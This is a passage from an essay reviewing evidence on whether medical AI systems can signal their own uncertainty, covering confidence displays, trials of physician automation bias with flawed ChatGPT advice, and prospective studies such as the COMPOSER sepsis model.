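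Learning which signs of uncertainty go with errors can produce a better score. In *DEGRE*, Hong (2026) trained a small network to predict errors from several models' average confidence and how much they disagreed. Hong measured performance by the area under a curve that plots the error rate of the answered cases against the share of cases answered, where smaller is better. Over twelve sets of medical images, the area was on average 68.2% smaller than with a standard group of models. This is a large relative improvement, but it doesn't show how many errors remain at the threshold a hospital would use.

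### Showing people how reliable the advice is

A hospital may prefer to show every answer with an indication of how far to trust it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several such indications in an experiment where 272 members of the public judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants received advice from a model that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw that overall figure, some saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and some saw its accuracy on similar people.

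The model's advice was wrong on eight of the 40 people. The researchers chose these cases so that the confidence and similar-case figures were low for four of them, which served as a warning, and misleadingly high for the other four. The last two columns show participants' odds of following the wrong advice, relative to those of participants who saw the advice alone.

| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Odds of following wrong advice, figure low | Odds of following wrong advice, figure high |
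|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 78.0% | – | – |
| Advice alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Advice and overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.38 | 1.31 |
| Advice and confidence | 82.5% | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Advice and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.55 | 1.88 |

Only the groups that saw the model's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better than people with no advice. Knowing the model's overall accuracy made participants follow it more often, but the figure was the same for every case, so it couldn't help them decide when to follow it. In a study of 225 people who judged reviews, satellite images and birds, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023, *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*) also found that telling people how a model performs on particular groups of cases can improve the accuracy of person and model together.

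The table's last column shows that participants were more likely to accept wrong advice when the figure was misleadingly high than when they saw no figure. A score based on self-agreement would be misleadingly high on every reproducible error, so showing it to a doctor could make those errors harder to catch.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article for physicians by the same four researchers and a new co-author, describes similar-case accuracy as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original figures support this only when similar-case accuracy is compared with showing the AI's confidence, and that difference was not statistically significant. Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. Doctors rarely get feedback this quickly, so they might take longer to learn how much to trust a score.

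### Whether physicians notice the errors

When a system shows a wrong answer without a warning, the patient depends on the physician to notice, and US policy already assumes that physicians will. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes the Federation of State Medical Boards' position that the physician "is ultimately responsible for the use of AI".

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians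 consulted ChatGPT.

Physicians given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Three of the six cases in the flawed set contained an error. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the flawed cases was about 28 points. The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled by flawed recommendations. Every physician had received the training, so the trial can't support Ashoo's conclusion that it made no difference.

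Ashoo also describes a study from September 2026 in which junior clinicians checked medical information written by GPT-4o. They detected 15.8% of its false statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the stakes were higher. The encounters were simulated, and experienced doctors may do better. But at that rate, clinicians would catch only two or three of the 15 errors that the cheapest policy in the earlier example leaves unflagged.

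Physicians seem to catch errors better when they can compare the text with what happened. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 notes drafted by a language model. One note recorded a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians who worked on it removed the false entry, and the least experienced left it in. One error is very little evidence, but physicians can more easily see that a patient has no splint than that a plausible diagnosis is wrong.

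Warnings about specific cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than those of the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

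The income experiment suggests that the traffic light helped more than the overall accuracy figure, but the trial tested them only together. Three other language models from different families produced the ratings, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT could have flagged its own errors. The errors were planted, so they may have been easier to recognise than a model's own.

### Prospective clinical evidence

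The most direct evidence would come from a study that recorded which answers a model flagged as doubtful during real care and later compared those flags with confirmed diagnoses or other outcomes. A short PubMed search found no such study of a language model flagging its own answers, although one may exist. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of blistering diseases of the mouth, lists whether calibrated uncertainty can safely guide referral as a question for future research.

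The nearest example is COMPOSER, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from laboratory results and vital signs. It is not a language model. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, designed it to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of making a prediction. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that COMPOSER's use in two emergency departments was associated with a 17% relative fall in deaths from sepsis in hospital.

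This result can't establish that the "indeterminate" label was responsible, because the whole system was introduced at once as part of a programme to improve care. The label also marks cases that differ from the training data, so it can miss errors on patients who resemble those in the data. In the newer system, cases with uncertain risk scores go first to another model, a language model that considers 19 possible conditions.

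Colonoscopy would suit the missing study well, because a laboratory can examine each polyp once it is removed. *Advancements in real-time oncology diagnosis* describes a study at several hospitals in which doctors used an AI system to help classify small polyps. Polyps could be labelled "uncertain", and the doctors removed every polyp they imaged, whatever its label. *Human-Machine Interaction in Optical Polyp Diagnosis* uses laboratory results to assess when doctors were right to accept or reject an AI system's classification. This tests the doctors' ability to detect errors.

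In *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy*, a study from Singapore, the AI system sometimes returned "no prediction". The researchers excluded those polyps from their analysis, so readers can't tell from the accuracy figures whether the system would have misclassified them. Researchers could find out only if the system stored each withheld answer for comparison with the laboratory result.
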